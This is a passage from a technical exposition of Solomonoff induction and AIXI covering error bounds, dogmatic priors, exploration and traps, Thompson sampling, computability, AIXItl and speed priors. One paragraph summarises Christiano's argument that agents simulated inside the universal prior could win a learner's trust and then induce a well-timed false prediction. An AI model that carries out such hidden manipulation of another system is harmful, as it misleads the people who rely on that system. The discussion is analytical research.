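In general, the theorem's limit on errors cannot be lowered much. Suppose there are 1,024 deterministic environments with equal prior weights, one for each possible sequence of first ten bits. Any prediction rule gets all ten bits wrong in one of these environments, and the theorem's limit here is 2 ln 1024, or about 13.9 errors.

### When the errors occur

The theorem gives no time step after which the errors stop. In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) explain that the Solomonoff prior is too general for useful statements about its accuracy at any particular step. Such statements are often possible for simpler classes. For independent draws from a fixed distribution, for example, the typical error after n observations is proportional to 1/√n.

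For any computable rate of decline, however slow, the mixture's error exceeds that rate at infinitely many steps, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Suppose the true sequence is computable, and consider a program that copies it up to step n − 1 and then prints the wrong symbol at step n. This program needs only about K(n) bits more than the true one, where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n, so the mixture gives the wrong symbol at step n a probability of at least some constant times 2^(−K(n)). A number such as ten to the power of a million takes only a few dozen bits to describe, so the mixture gives the wrong symbol more probability at that step than at most earlier steps.

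Leike describes this convergence as both fast and slow, because the total error is small but single errors can come arbitrarily late. His formula for the slow part is too strong. It puts a lower limit on the error at every step, and these limits sum to infinity, which contradicts Solomonoff's bound. The argument from late deviations supports only the weaker claim that errors that large occur at infinitely many steps.

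The bound can also be far too generous. Chernov and colleagues give the example of a learner that receives the same random-looking image of 512 × 512 pixels again and again. The image takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the standard bound allows a total error of 4.4 million. Any sensible predictor would expect the same image after seeing it a few times. Their remedy is to measure the complexity of μ given the data already seen. After l observations the expected future error is at most

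(K(μ | h_l) + K(l)) ln 2

plus a constant. Here K(μ | h_l) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ with the history as an extra input. One copy of the image supplies nearly all the information there is, so the future error is at most a constant.

The guarantees have two other limits. K(μ) is not computable, so someone who knows one program for the environment can calculate a valid bound but can't be sure it is the best one. Convergence with probability one also allows exceptions. Chernov and colleagues point out that the mixture's probabilities keep oscillating around the true ones on some sequences that pass every computable test of randomness.

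### Learning the results of one's own policy

For an agent, the quantity of interest is the value of a policy. V_ν^π(h) is the expected discounted future reward in environment ν after history h if the agent follows policy π. Dividing by the total remaining discount weight keeps it between 0 and 1, given rewards between 0 and 1. Leike proves that, for any policy π and any true environment μ in the class,

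V_ξ^π(h_t) − V_μ^π(h_t) → 0

with probability one, when π generates the actions and μ the percepts. The proof again uses dominance, which implies that the mixture's probabilities for entire futures approach the true ones, and not only those for the next percept. Two environments that give nearly equal probabilities to all futures must also give nearly equal values.

Both values are for the policy the agent follows, which is why this kind of learning is called "on-policy". The theorem does not cover actions the agent never takes.

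The two buttons from the discussion of AIXI illustrate the difference. The left button always gives a reward of 0.45, and the right button gives 1 only under one of the two programs, which we can call generous. Suppose the agent assigns the generous program probability p and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. Pressing left forever has a value of 0.45. Trying the right button once and then always pressing the better one has a value of p + (1 − p) × 0.99 × 0.45, so the trial is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.0081.

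If the generous program is six bits longer than the other, p is 1/65, or 0.0154, and the agent tries the right button. If it is seven bits longer, p is 1/129, or 0.0078, and the agent presses left forever. Both programs give the same reward for pressing left, so p never changes. The agent predicts all its rewards perfectly, but if the generous program is the true one, it misses more than half of the reward it could have earned. One extra bit in the prior would add at most 0.69 to a predictor's total squared error, but this agent keeps losing reward at every step.

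### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing", one can construct a prior over all computable environments under which AIXI obeys π in nearly all circumstances. They call it the dogmatic prior.

The construction uses an environment ν that behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent deviates, the reward becomes zero and remains zero forever. A program can check whether the agent is following π, so ν belongs to the class of lower semicomputable environments. The new mixture is

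ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Every environment in the class still has positive weight, so ξ′ is a legitimate universal mixture.

While the agent follows π, ν assigns every percept the same probability as ξ does, so no evidence can change their odds. With ε = 0.01, the posterior weights of ν and ξ stay at 0.990 and 0.0099. If the agent deviates, it receives no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so deviation is worth at most 0.0099. The agent therefore follows π whenever it expects π to yield more than 0.01.

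A dogmatic prior can make the agent do worse than chance. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, let π be a policy that gets only every third bit right. An agent with a dogmatic prior for π earns 1/3 per step on average, while random guessing earns 1/2. Such a prior can also make an agent that chooses among slot machines stay forever with any machine that sometimes pays.

ξ′ predicts almost as well as ξ. It assigns every history at least 1/200 of the probability that ξ assigns, so Solomonoff's bound rises by only ln 200, or about 5.3. No measure of predictive accuracy along the agent's own path would reveal the problem.

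Another of their constructions, the indifference prior, works for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. The universal machine first reads m random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions. All sequences of actions then have the same expected consequences, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties. Every program for this machine is longer than m bits, so Solomonoff's bound is also useless for the first m steps of prediction.

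Leike and Hutter accept that both machines are unnatural. The theorems prove that such priors exist, but not how common they are. Requiring that a good machine and a reference machine can imitate each other with short interpreters would not exclude dogmatic machines with simple policies. A dogmatic machine can imitate the reference machine with an interpreter of a few bits, and the length of the interpreter in the other direction depends on the complexity of π, which is very low for "do nothing". The requirement also shifts the problem to choosing the reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by asking how easily machines simulate one another, but Leike and Hutter report that the stationary distribution his method needs does not exist.

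The button example is still a reason to take the result seriously, because one bit of prior weight is enough to stop exploration permanently in that example, even without a vindictive environment.

### Why Pareto optimality says little

AIXI maximises expected reward under its own mixture by definition. Calling it optimal in a more objective sense requires a criterion that does not refer to the prior. One candidate is Pareto optimality, which a policy has in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property.

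Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If some policy σ did at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in at least one, the two policies would have to choose different actions after some history that both can reach. But some environment reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable, and π does better in it than σ, which contradicts the assumption. A POMDP with finitely many states can implement the environment, so every policy is also Pareto optimal in that smaller class.

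Pareto optimality is a weak criterion for prediction too. Hutter showed that the mixture is a Pareto-optimal predictor, but so is any computable probability measure, because no other predictor does as well when the data come from that measure. Solomonoff's bound gives the mixture a much stronger guarantee, but AIXI has no comparable one.

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a different measure, which scores a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same machine. If the machines differ, the measure can put nearly all the weight on an environment that gives zero reward forever after AIXI's first action and a reward of 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores close to zero, while the best possible score is close to one.

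### Irreversible mistakes

Those environments contain traps, situations from which the agent cannot recover. Traps limit every learner, Bayesian or not. Suppose that in one environment, taking action α first leads to a reward of 1 on every step, and taking β first leads to a reward of 0 on every step. In a second environment, the rewards are swapped. If an agent picks α first with probability q, its expected loss over n steps, compared with the best policy, is (1 − q)n in the first environment and qn in the second, so it is at least n/2 in one of them. Data cannot help, because the agent can learn which environment it is in only by taking the first action, which is irreversible.

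This loss relative to the best policy is called regret. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss per step tends to zero, and we can say the agent learns to act well. The example shows that no agent achieves this in all computable environments.

The standard remedy is to exclude traps. Leike gives two conditions for environments with states. In an ergodic environment, every policy gets from any state to any other in finite expected time, so no mistake is permanent. A weakly communicating environment only requires that, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other. For ergodic Markov decision processes, whose states the agent can see, Leike cites an algorithm by Peter Auer and colleagues whose regret, or total loss, after t steps is at most about dS√(At), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and d is the average number of steps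 needed to travel between states. Quadrupling the number of steps doubles this bound, so the bound on the loss per step halves.

Hutter's self-optimising theorem of 2002 is more general. If a single policy's value approaches the best possible value in every environment of a class, then so does the value of the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior over that class. Leike and Hutter point out that the theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy meets its condition there. Even without traps, an environment may start to reward a previously worthless action at any time, however late, so the agent has to keep testing such actions forever, and it usually does worse than it could while testing them.

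A weaker requirement, asymptotic optimality on average, is that the gap between the agent's value and the best value still available shrinks to zero when averaged over time. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI fails this too. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp meets it by switching from pursuing reward to a period of pure exploration whenever it expects to learn enough about its environment. Leike and Hutter doubt that meeting this requirement makes BayesExp a good agent, because it has to take actions that it believes will probably be very harmful or dangerous. Entering a trap can even help it meet the requirement, since the best value still available there may be zero, which any policy achieves.

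### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments, is a simpler way of adding exploration. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior and acts for a period as if that environment were the true one. It then updates the posterior with what it has seen and draws again. An environment with a posterior weight of one per cent thus determines the agent's behaviour in about one period out of a hundred.

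In the version that Leike analyses, the length of a period is the effective horizon, the number of steps that contains all but a small fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. If the agent multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay and ε is 0.01, a period lasts 459 steps. Periods have to be long because a plan may take many steps to produce reward, and drawing a new environment at every step could keep interrupting it. The agent gradually lowers ε, so the periods tend to become longer.

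Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the expected gap between its value and the optimal value shrinks to zero. The class of environments must be countable and contain the true environment, and the prior must give every member positive weight. Environments may be random, have hidden states and contain traps. The result holds for any such prior, including dogmatic ones.

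With the two buttons and a prior probability of 1/129 for the generous program, AIXI never presses the right button. A Thompson sampler draws the generous program once in 129 periods on average. If the periods stay at 459 steps, this takes about 59,000 steps, after which the agent knows the truth for certain. But the theorem gives no general bound on the wait, which could be extremely long under a prior that gives the true environment a weight of 2^(−100).

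Like BayesExp, a Thompson sampler can lose all future reward and still count as asymptotically optimal. If the threat in a dogmatic prior is real, the agent will eventually sample an environment without the threat, deviate from the prescribed policy and receive no reward from then on. Its value then equals the optimal value, because no policy can get more than zero from that point.

To get a guarantee about total reward, Leike must also assume that the environment is recoverable. Roughly, this means that whatever the agent has done so far, the best value still available approaches what it would have been had the agent acted optimally from the start. If this holds and the discount function meets some conditions, which geometric discounting does, then every asymptotically optimal policy, including Thompson sampling, has regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps.

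Whether Thompson sampling is better than AIXI depends on how much one trusts the prior. AIXI has the highest expected reward of any agent under the prior, so by that measure any experiment beyond those AIXI would choose is a waste. Thompson sampling gives up some of that reward for a guarantee that holds even if the prior is bad, but the guarantee is worth having only where mistakes are reversible.

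### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

All these values depend on how one treats the probability that a semimeasure leaves unassigned. It is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies and receives no more reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death, and suggest that it may instead represent ignorance about what happens next.

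On this second view, a semimeasure stands for the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. The missing probability can go to any continuation of the history. Wyeth and Hutter calculate a single value with the Choquet integral, which generalises the ordinary expectation to non-additive probabilities. For these semimeasures and bounded utilities, the integral equals the lowest expected utility over the distributions in the set, so the agent plans for the worst case.

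Their example is an environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and never ends the interaction. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). If ending means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 1 is better. If ending means ignorance, the worst case is that rewards continue at the lowest possible level, which is 1. Always choosing action 2 then gives 1 at every step, plus another 1 at step t with probability 2^(−t). This is worth 4/3 in total, so action 2 is better.

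The reversal depends on every reward in the example being at least 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations give the same value if there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative and one is zero. The worst continuation is then an endless run of zeros, which has the same value as death. Most work on AIXI assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the choice of interpretation makes no difference there.

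It matters for the broader class of agents that Wyeth and Hutter want to define, which can maximise any continuous function of the history instead of a sum of rewards. Continuity means roughly that the distant future has little effect on the function's value. Without it, there may be no best policy. For example, if the first press of a button at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t and there is no penalty for delay, waiting one more step is always better. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. A better-founded way of normalising the semimeasure might replace the worst case.

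### Agents inside the hypotheses

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different worry about the prior in a 2016 blog post, *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of these. If they worked out that agents elsewhere base decisions on the universal prior, they could make their universe's output match such an agent's percepts until the agent trusted it, then change the output when a false prediction would benefit them. Christiano argues that these programs might together outweigh the straightforward description of the agent's world, which needs extra bits to specify where in that world the percepts occur. The main reply is that Solomonoff's bound holds whatever else is in the class. If the manipulative programs start with 2^20 times the weight of the true environment, a single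 prediction that gives the actual percept 2^(−20) times its true probability makes the two weights equal. The programs can therefore cause only a limited number of errors. But the bound ignores the consequences of errors, and in an environment with traps one well-timed error may do irreversible harm. Nobody has established how much weight such programs have, so it is not known whether this failure would occur.

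### Errors of the ideal and errors of approximation

Even a learner with unlimited computing power would make all the errors described so far. It would need time to identify its environment, might never try the best action, and could fall into a trap. A computable substitute adds a second kind of error, because its predictions differ from the mixture's. For prediction, averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the substitute's expected squared error is the mixture's expected squared error plus the expected squared distance between their predictions. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses this decomposition.

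Approximation errors don't simply add up when an agent acts. In the button example, an approximate agent that estimates the generous program's probability at 0.0082 instead of 0.0078 will try the right button. If the generous program is true, it earns more than twice as much as the exact agent. If the right button had led to a trap, the same small error could have lost it everything.

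## Why the exact learner cannot be computed, and what cut-offs lose

No program can calculate the Solomonoff prior, its predictions or AIXI's actions. They are uncomputable to different degrees, which determine how well a very long calculation could approximate them.

### Levels of computability

A quantity is computable if a program can calculate it to any requested accuracy. Lower semicomputability, the weaker property used in the definition of the environment class, requires only that a program can approximate the quantity from below. Suppose we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and add up 2^(−i) over every i whose program eventually halts. We can approximate this sum by running all the programs in parallel and adding 2^(−i) whenever program i halts. The estimate never falls, and it converges to the right value. But if program 3 is still running after a billion steps, we can't tell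 whether its 1/8 is still to come. If we had a method for calculating the sum to any accuracy, we could use it to determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

Computability in the limit is weaker still. The estimates converge but may rise and fall on the way. Leike and Hutter compare this to an anytime algorithm, which the user can interrupt at any moment for a provisional answer. The answer is close to the right one if the program has run long enough, but the user doesn't know how long that is. Anything beyond this level is out of reach for an ordinary computer, even with unlimited time. It would take a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program halts.

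Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, placed the parts of the theory on this scale.

| Quantity | Level |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior M(x) | Approximable from below |
| Predictions from M | Computable in the limit |
| Normalised M and its predictions | Computable in the limit |
| Measure mixture | Not computable in the limit, at least for some universal machines |
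| AIXI | Computable in the limit with the help of a halting oracle |
| ε-optimal AIXI, which stays within ε of the best value | Computable in the limit |
| ε-optimal agent that knows its (computable) environment | Computable |

AIXI is harder to compute than its predictions because of ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, the estimates of their values converge to the same number, but which estimate is higher may keep changing forever, so the choice between them may never settle. An agent that accepts a small loss can keep its present choice until another action looks better by a fixed margin. Because the estimates converge, its choice eventually stops changing.

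Leike and Hutter's proofs do not fully support their unqualified claim that AIXI is not computable in the limit. The 2015 paper proves this only for a particular universal machine and the older definition of value, which ignores rewards in futures that come to an end. For the recursive definition, which they prefer, their tables establish only that AIXI is not computable for some universal machines. A separate theorem extends this result to all universal machines, but it remains open whether AIXI is computable in the limit under the recursive definition.

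The last row of the table shows that the difficulty lies in learning rather than planning. An agent that knows its environment can ignore distant rewards that together carry less than ε/2 of the discount weight, and compute the rest by brute force.

### Estimates without error bars

Running programs to estimate M(x) gives a lower bound at every moment. Adding the probability of all the undecided programs gives an upper bound, since any of them might still print x. But the upper bound does not converge to M(x), because some undecided programs run forever without printing anything more, and their probability is never removed from the bound.

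There is also no way to calculate in advance how long to wait. If a formula gave a run time by which every program of up to L bits that will ever print x has done so, one could wait that long and conclude that the remaining programs never will. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

Predictions are harder to approximate, because each one is a ratio of two such estimates and can rise or fall even though both estimates only increase. Suppose that after an hour the search has found three programs of 20 bits that print x followed by a 1, and one that prints x followed by a 0. The estimated probability of a 1, after normalisation, is 3/4. A day later, a slow program of 17 bits prints x0. It counts as much as eight programs of 20 bits, so the estimate drops to 3/12, or 0.25. After a year, a program of 14 bits prints x1, and the estimate rises to 67/76, or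 0.88.

Leike and Hutter calculate how errors carry over to a ratio. If the estimates of a numerator f and a denominator g are each within δ of the truth, and δ is smaller than g, the ratio is wrong by less than

δ(f + g) / ((g − δ)g)

When f is half of g, δ must be about one per cent of g to guarantee an error of at most 0.015. After a thousand random-looking bits, g is around 2^(−1000), so both estimates must be accurate to more than 300 decimal places.

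No program can even approximate the predictions from below. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a short proof. If a program could do this, we could use it to build a sequence as follows. We consider longer and longer runs of 1s, improving the lower estimates of the probability that another 1 follows each run, until one estimate passes 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the exact learner converges on every computable sequence. We then put a 0 after that run, continue with 1s until it happens again, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, but at each of its infinitely many 0s the learner assigns more than half the probability to the wrong symbol. The learner therefore never converges on it, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem.

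### The diagonal argument

A simpler construction of the same type defeats every computable predictor. Let ρ be any computable rule that gives probabilities for the next bit. Build a sequence z one bit at a time:

z_t = 0 if ρ(1 | z_1 … z_{t−1}) > 1/2, and z_t = 1 otherwise

Each bit is the one to which ρ gives the lower probability, with ties going to 1. A program can compute z by running ρ and doing the opposite, so the environment that produces z with certainty is in the class of computable environments. At every step, ρ gives the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2. The squared errors for the two possible bits are equal, so together they come to

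2(1 − ρ(z_t | z_1 … z_{t−1}))² ≥ 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2

After n steps the cumulative squared error is at least n/2, and the log-loss is at least n ln 2. Neither has any limit.

A program that can only calculate ρ to a chosen accuracy may be unable to decide whether a probability is exactly 1/2. It can instead estimate the probability to within 0.01 and output the bit with the lower estimated probability. The true probability of that bit under ρ is then at most 0.51, so the squared error is still at least 2 × 0.49², or about 0.48, at every step.

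The sequence may be very simple. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of predicting from frequencies, assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1 after k 1s in n bits. This probability starts at 1/2, so z begins with a 1. It then rises to 2/3, so z continues with a 0, which brings it back to 1/2. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

The exact learner predicts such sequences well. If the program for ρ has 10,000 bits and doing the opposite of what ρ predicts takes another 100, the true environment has a complexity of at most 10,100 bits. The exact learner's total squared error never exceeds about 7,001, while the error of ρ passes that figure after about 14,000 steps and keeps growing. Improving ρ does not help, since the improved predictor has a diagonal sequence of its own. If the exact learner were computable, it would have one too,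 and Solomonoff's bound would be false. The argument does not establish how much prior weight such environments have, so a predictor can fail in this way and still do well on average.

Leike and Hutter use a similar environment to prove that AIXI is not computable for any universal machine. If AIXI were computable, a program could work out its actions, give reward 0 as long as the agent takes them, and give reward 1 forever after the first deviation. AIXI would learn to predict the results of its own policy, so its expected value would approach zero and eventually fall below w_μ, the prior weight of this environment. Deviating would have an expected value of at least w_μ, because it gives reward 1 forever if this environment is the true one. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program can work out its actions. Every computable agent with a deterministic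 policy also has an environment like this, where it never receives any reward.

### Putnam's objection and the "gold standard"

Hilary Putnam published the diagonal argument in 1963 as an objection to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formal rule for learning from evidence. Putnam required that the rule eventually detect every computable pattern and that it be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. The diagonal argument proves that no rule meets both conditions.

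The class of computable measures has no member that dominates all the others, but the larger class of lower semicomputable semimeasures does, and the Solomonoff prior is one such member. If being approximable from below is enough to make a method usable, Solomonoff and Levin's theory seems to provide a universal method that belongs to its own class.

Sterkenburg rejects this. The prior can be approximated from below, but the predictions, which are the purpose of the method, cannot. Allowing all predictors that are computable in the limit does not help, because the diagonal argument still works if the diagonal program has a halting oracle, and it keeps working at every higher level. In practice, anyone who has to make a prediction must also stop improving the estimate at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and has a diagonal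 sequence. If no computable rule does, the method cannot be carried out by computation. Sterkenburg adds that someone willing to give up computability altogether could use a mixture of all computable measures, which avoids semimeasures.

Solomonoff argued in 1997 that the theory can serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" that practical systems approximate. Sterkenburg replies that for any computable predictor one can find a universal machine and a cut-off that make it count as an approximation, so calling it one is uninformative. Every approximation also loses the universal convergence that made the ideal attractive. Two approximations need not even converge to the same predictions, so someone who relies on them can't argue that the choice of universal machine stops mattering in the long run. In his view, all that remains is the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks designers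 would do better to study the assumptions that their learning methods inevitably make.

The objection that the approximation is empty depends on choosing the machine after seeing the predictor. If a designer fixes the machine first, higher cut-offs admit more environments, and one can prove which environments a given cut-off covers. This falls short of universal learning, as Sterkenburg says, but it still gives the approximation some content. How much depends on which environments a computable version can cover and how much computation that takes.

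### Cutting the prior at a length and a run time

The most direct approximation feeds the universal machine only L random bits and stops it after s steps. With L = 20 and s = 1,000,000, there are about a million possible inputs, and running them all takes up to 10^12 steps. Each additional bit doubles this maximum.

If the learner considers only programs of at most L bits and runs each for at most s steps, it loses environments that have no program that short, and those whose short programs are too slow to reproduce the history within s steps. If the machine prints at most one bit per step, no program can reproduce a history longer than s bits in that time, so the time limit has to grow with the history or it will eventually exclude every environment.

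The limit on length also excludes random environments. The toy machine from the earlier section produces coin tosses by copying its input, so with 20 bits of input it runs out after 19 tosses. To keep random environments in the class, one has to limit the length of each environment's description instead, and have the environment calculate the probability of the whole history. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defines such a mixture, with limits on length and computation time, and it dominates every environment within those limits. An agent that uses this mixture needs about 2^l times as much computation as one that knows its environment, where l is the limit on length.

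Because of this dominance, Solomonoff's bound still holds for every environment that remains after the cut-off. The bound can tighten slightly, since rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one increases them. It does not apply to an environment that was removed, where how well the learner predicts depends on how closely the remaining candidates can approximate that environment.

The environments lost to a cut-off can be simple. A program can generate the diagonal sequence by running the cut-off learner and outputting the opposite of each prediction. This takes roughly 2^L × s steps per bit, but the program contains little more than the learner's instructions and the numbers L and s. If the program fits into 350 bits, the exact learner's total squared error on the sequence is at most about 243. A cut-off learner with L = 1,000 allows programs of that length, but its time limit excludes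 this one, and its error is at least 1/2 at every step.

### AIXItl

An agent has to limit its planning as well as its predictions. Ideally, it would take at most t steps per action and do at least as well as any other agent with the same limit. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says that such an agent may not exist, for the same reason that no measure computable within a time limit dominates all the others. Hutter therefore settled for AIXItl, an agent that is slower by a constant factor and is named after its limits on time and length.

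AIXItl searches over policies, which are programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. With each action, a program also outputs an estimate of the value it will achieve. AIXItl first goes through all proofs of up to l_P bits and keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof that their estimates never exceed their true value under the mixture ξ. At every step, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Without the proof requirement, it would follow a useless program that always output the maximum value as its estimate.

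According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, the search for proofs takes time proportional to l_P² × 2^(l_P), and each action afterwards takes time proportional to 2^l × t. If t is a millisecond and the constant of proportionality is one, an action takes about 12 days for l = 30 and about 35 years for l = 40.

The limits apply to policies, so ξ still includes all its environments. AIXItl is guaranteed always to follow a program whose proven estimate of its own value is at least as high as that of any other candidate within the limits. This excludes policies that are too long or too slow, and even excellent policies if no short proof shows that their estimates are reliable. AIXItl also compares policies by their estimates rather than their results, so it prefers a policy worth 0.4 that estimates its value correctly to a policy worth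 0.9 that estimates its value at 0.3.

### Speed priors

A strict time limit treats a program that needs one step too many the same as one that needs a trillion too many. A speed prior instead reduces a program's weight gradually as its run time grows. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) introduced the idea because the Solomonoff prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

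His prior is based on a search that proceeds in phases. In phase i, every program p of up to i bits gets 2^(i − ℓ(p)) steps, so shorter programs get more time. A program that prints x in phase i contributes 2^(−i) × 2^(−ℓ(p)) to the probability of x. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that, up to a constant factor, the total is

Σ_p 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

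where the sum runs over the programs that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p needs to do so. They also proposed a variant that penalises length only once:

Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

In the variant, doubling a program's run time halves its weight, just as adding one bit to the program does. A program of 10 bits that needs 1,024 steps has a weight of 2^(−10) in the Solomonoff prior, 2^(−20) in the variant and about 2^(−30) in Schmidhuber's prior.

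In the variant, all the strings that take more than t steps to compute have a combined probability of at most 1/t. No program drops out completely, but every program loses weight as the history grows, because printing a longer history takes more time. For example, a program that needs n² steps to print n bits has a weight proportional to 1/n². The Solomonoff prior gives every history at least a constant fraction of its true probability, but in the variant this minimum fraction shrinks as a power of the history's length n. The bound on the KL divergence D_n therefore grows in proportion to log n instead of staying constant.

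Filan and colleagues prove this for every environment whose probabilities a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Their theorem is about prediction without actions. It covers any process with finitely many hidden states whose transition and observation probabilities are fractions, such as candidate A, because the belief update calculates the probability of a history quickly enough.

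Suppose the true sequence is deterministic, and a 100-bit program prints its first n bits in n² steps. Then D_n is at most 100 ln 2 + 2 ln n, and a predictor that always guesses the likelier bit makes at most 2D_n errors, or about 194 in the first million steps and 222 in the first billion. With the Solomonoff prior, the bound for the same program is about 139 errors, however long the sequence runs. In random environments, the predictor's extra loss over one that knows the true distribution grows no faster than √(n log n), so the average extra loss per step tends to zero.

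For Schmidhuber's prior, the proof works only for deterministic sequences. A program that prints random data must read the random bits as part of its input, and this prior penalizes the program twice for each bit. For 1,000 coin tosses, the double penalty alone adds 693 nats to the bound on D_n, which is too much for the bound to be useful. Filan and colleagues suspect that no comparable guarantee holds for random environments, but have not proved it.

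Unlike the Solomonoff prior, both speed priors allow the approximation error to be bounded. After k phases of the search, the programs not yet counted can add at most 2^(−k) to a probability under Schmidhuber's prior, and at most 2/(k + 1) under the variant. After twenty phases, or about 40 million steps, the bound is below one in a million for Schmidhuber's prior but still 0.095 for the variant. Reducing the variant's bound to one in a million takes about two million phases, and the number of steps has some 600,000 digits.

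| | Schmidhuber's prior | Variant by Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time | Proportional to log n at most | Proportional to log n at most |
| Guarantee for random environments | None known | Extra loss grows no faster than √(n log n) |
| Time to approximate the prior for any string of n bits | Exponential in n | Doubly exponential in n |
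| Time on sequences computable in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |

These are upper limits on the running time, so faster algorithms may exist, but no polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate either prior on all strings. If one could, its diagonal sequence would also be computable in polynomial time. The prior would then make a number of errors proportional to log n on that sequence, but the sequence is constructed to force an error at every step.

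Vladimir Vovk found a faster alternative in 1989 by fixing the limits in advance. He considered environments whose probabilities a program can calculate within a chosen polynomial number of steps, while reading only a number of bits proportional to log n from the environment's description. A single polynomial-time predictor can learn all of these, but it has no guarantee for an environment that needs a higher power of n than the designer chose. The variant by Filan and colleagues covers every power without requiring that choice, but it runs too slowly to be usable in practice.

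## When the true environment is left out of the class

Solomonoff's bound is the logarithm of one over the prior weight of the true environment, so it is infinite if that weight is zero. A cut-off on program length or run time gives weight zero to some environments, and so does almost any model used in practice. Statisticians call a model misspecified if none of its members generated the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, considers misspecification more troublesome than a poor prior over a class that contains the truth. More data reduce the influence of the prior but generally not the effect of misspecification.

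### The closest member of the class

Suppose the data come from μ, and the class contains two candidates ν and ρ but not μ. Let d_ν be the KL divergence per step between μ and ν, and d_ρ the same for ρ. If the data are regular enough for long-run averages to settle down, the posterior odds after n steps are roughly

ln( w_ν(h_n) / w_ρ(h_n) ) ≈ ln( w_ν / w_ρ ) + n (d_ρ − d_ν)

The posterior odds in favor of the candidate with the smaller divergence therefore grow exponentially, even if that divergence is large. In 1966, Robert Berk proved more generally that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the members of the class closest to the truth in KL divergence.

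The member of the class closest to the true environment can still be useless for prediction. Suppose the true sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the class consists of nine coins that give a 1 with probability 0.1, 0.2, … or 0.9, all with equal prior weight. Each pair of bits "01" has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the fair coin and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 under the 0.4 and 0.6 coins, which are the next closest. After 500 pairs (1,000 steps), the odds in favour of the fair coin over either of these two are about 730 million to one.

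The learner is now practically certain of the fair coin, so it gives each next bit a probability of one half. The squared error is (1 − ½)² + (0 − ½)² = ½ per step, which adds up to about 500 after 1,000 steps and keeps growing at the same rate. A very short program prints the sequence, and if the class had included it with a prior weight of one in a million, the total squared error could never have exceeded ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8.

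At most, a posterior weight close to one shows that the other members of the class fit worse, and it can arise even when another member is equally close to the truth. Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin and the class contains only coins with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Each 1 multiplies the odds for the 0.6 coin by 1.5, and each 0 divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of 1s and 0s typically differ by about 100, so the odds are around 10^17 to one in favour of one of the wrong coins. Chance determines which coin is favoured, and the preference will reverse with enough further tosses.

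KL divergence is also an odd measure of closeness for some purposes. Suppose the alternating sequence has one bit in a hundred flipped at random, and the class contains only the strictly alternating program and the fair coin. The program is ruled out at the first flipped bit because it gave that bit probability zero. The learner then has only the coin and guesses wrong half the time, while the program would have been wrong one time in a hundred. Jewson traces this sensitivity to the log-loss, which goes to infinity as the probability assigned to the observed outcome goes to zero, so a single outlier can change the result.

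### Worse than the best member

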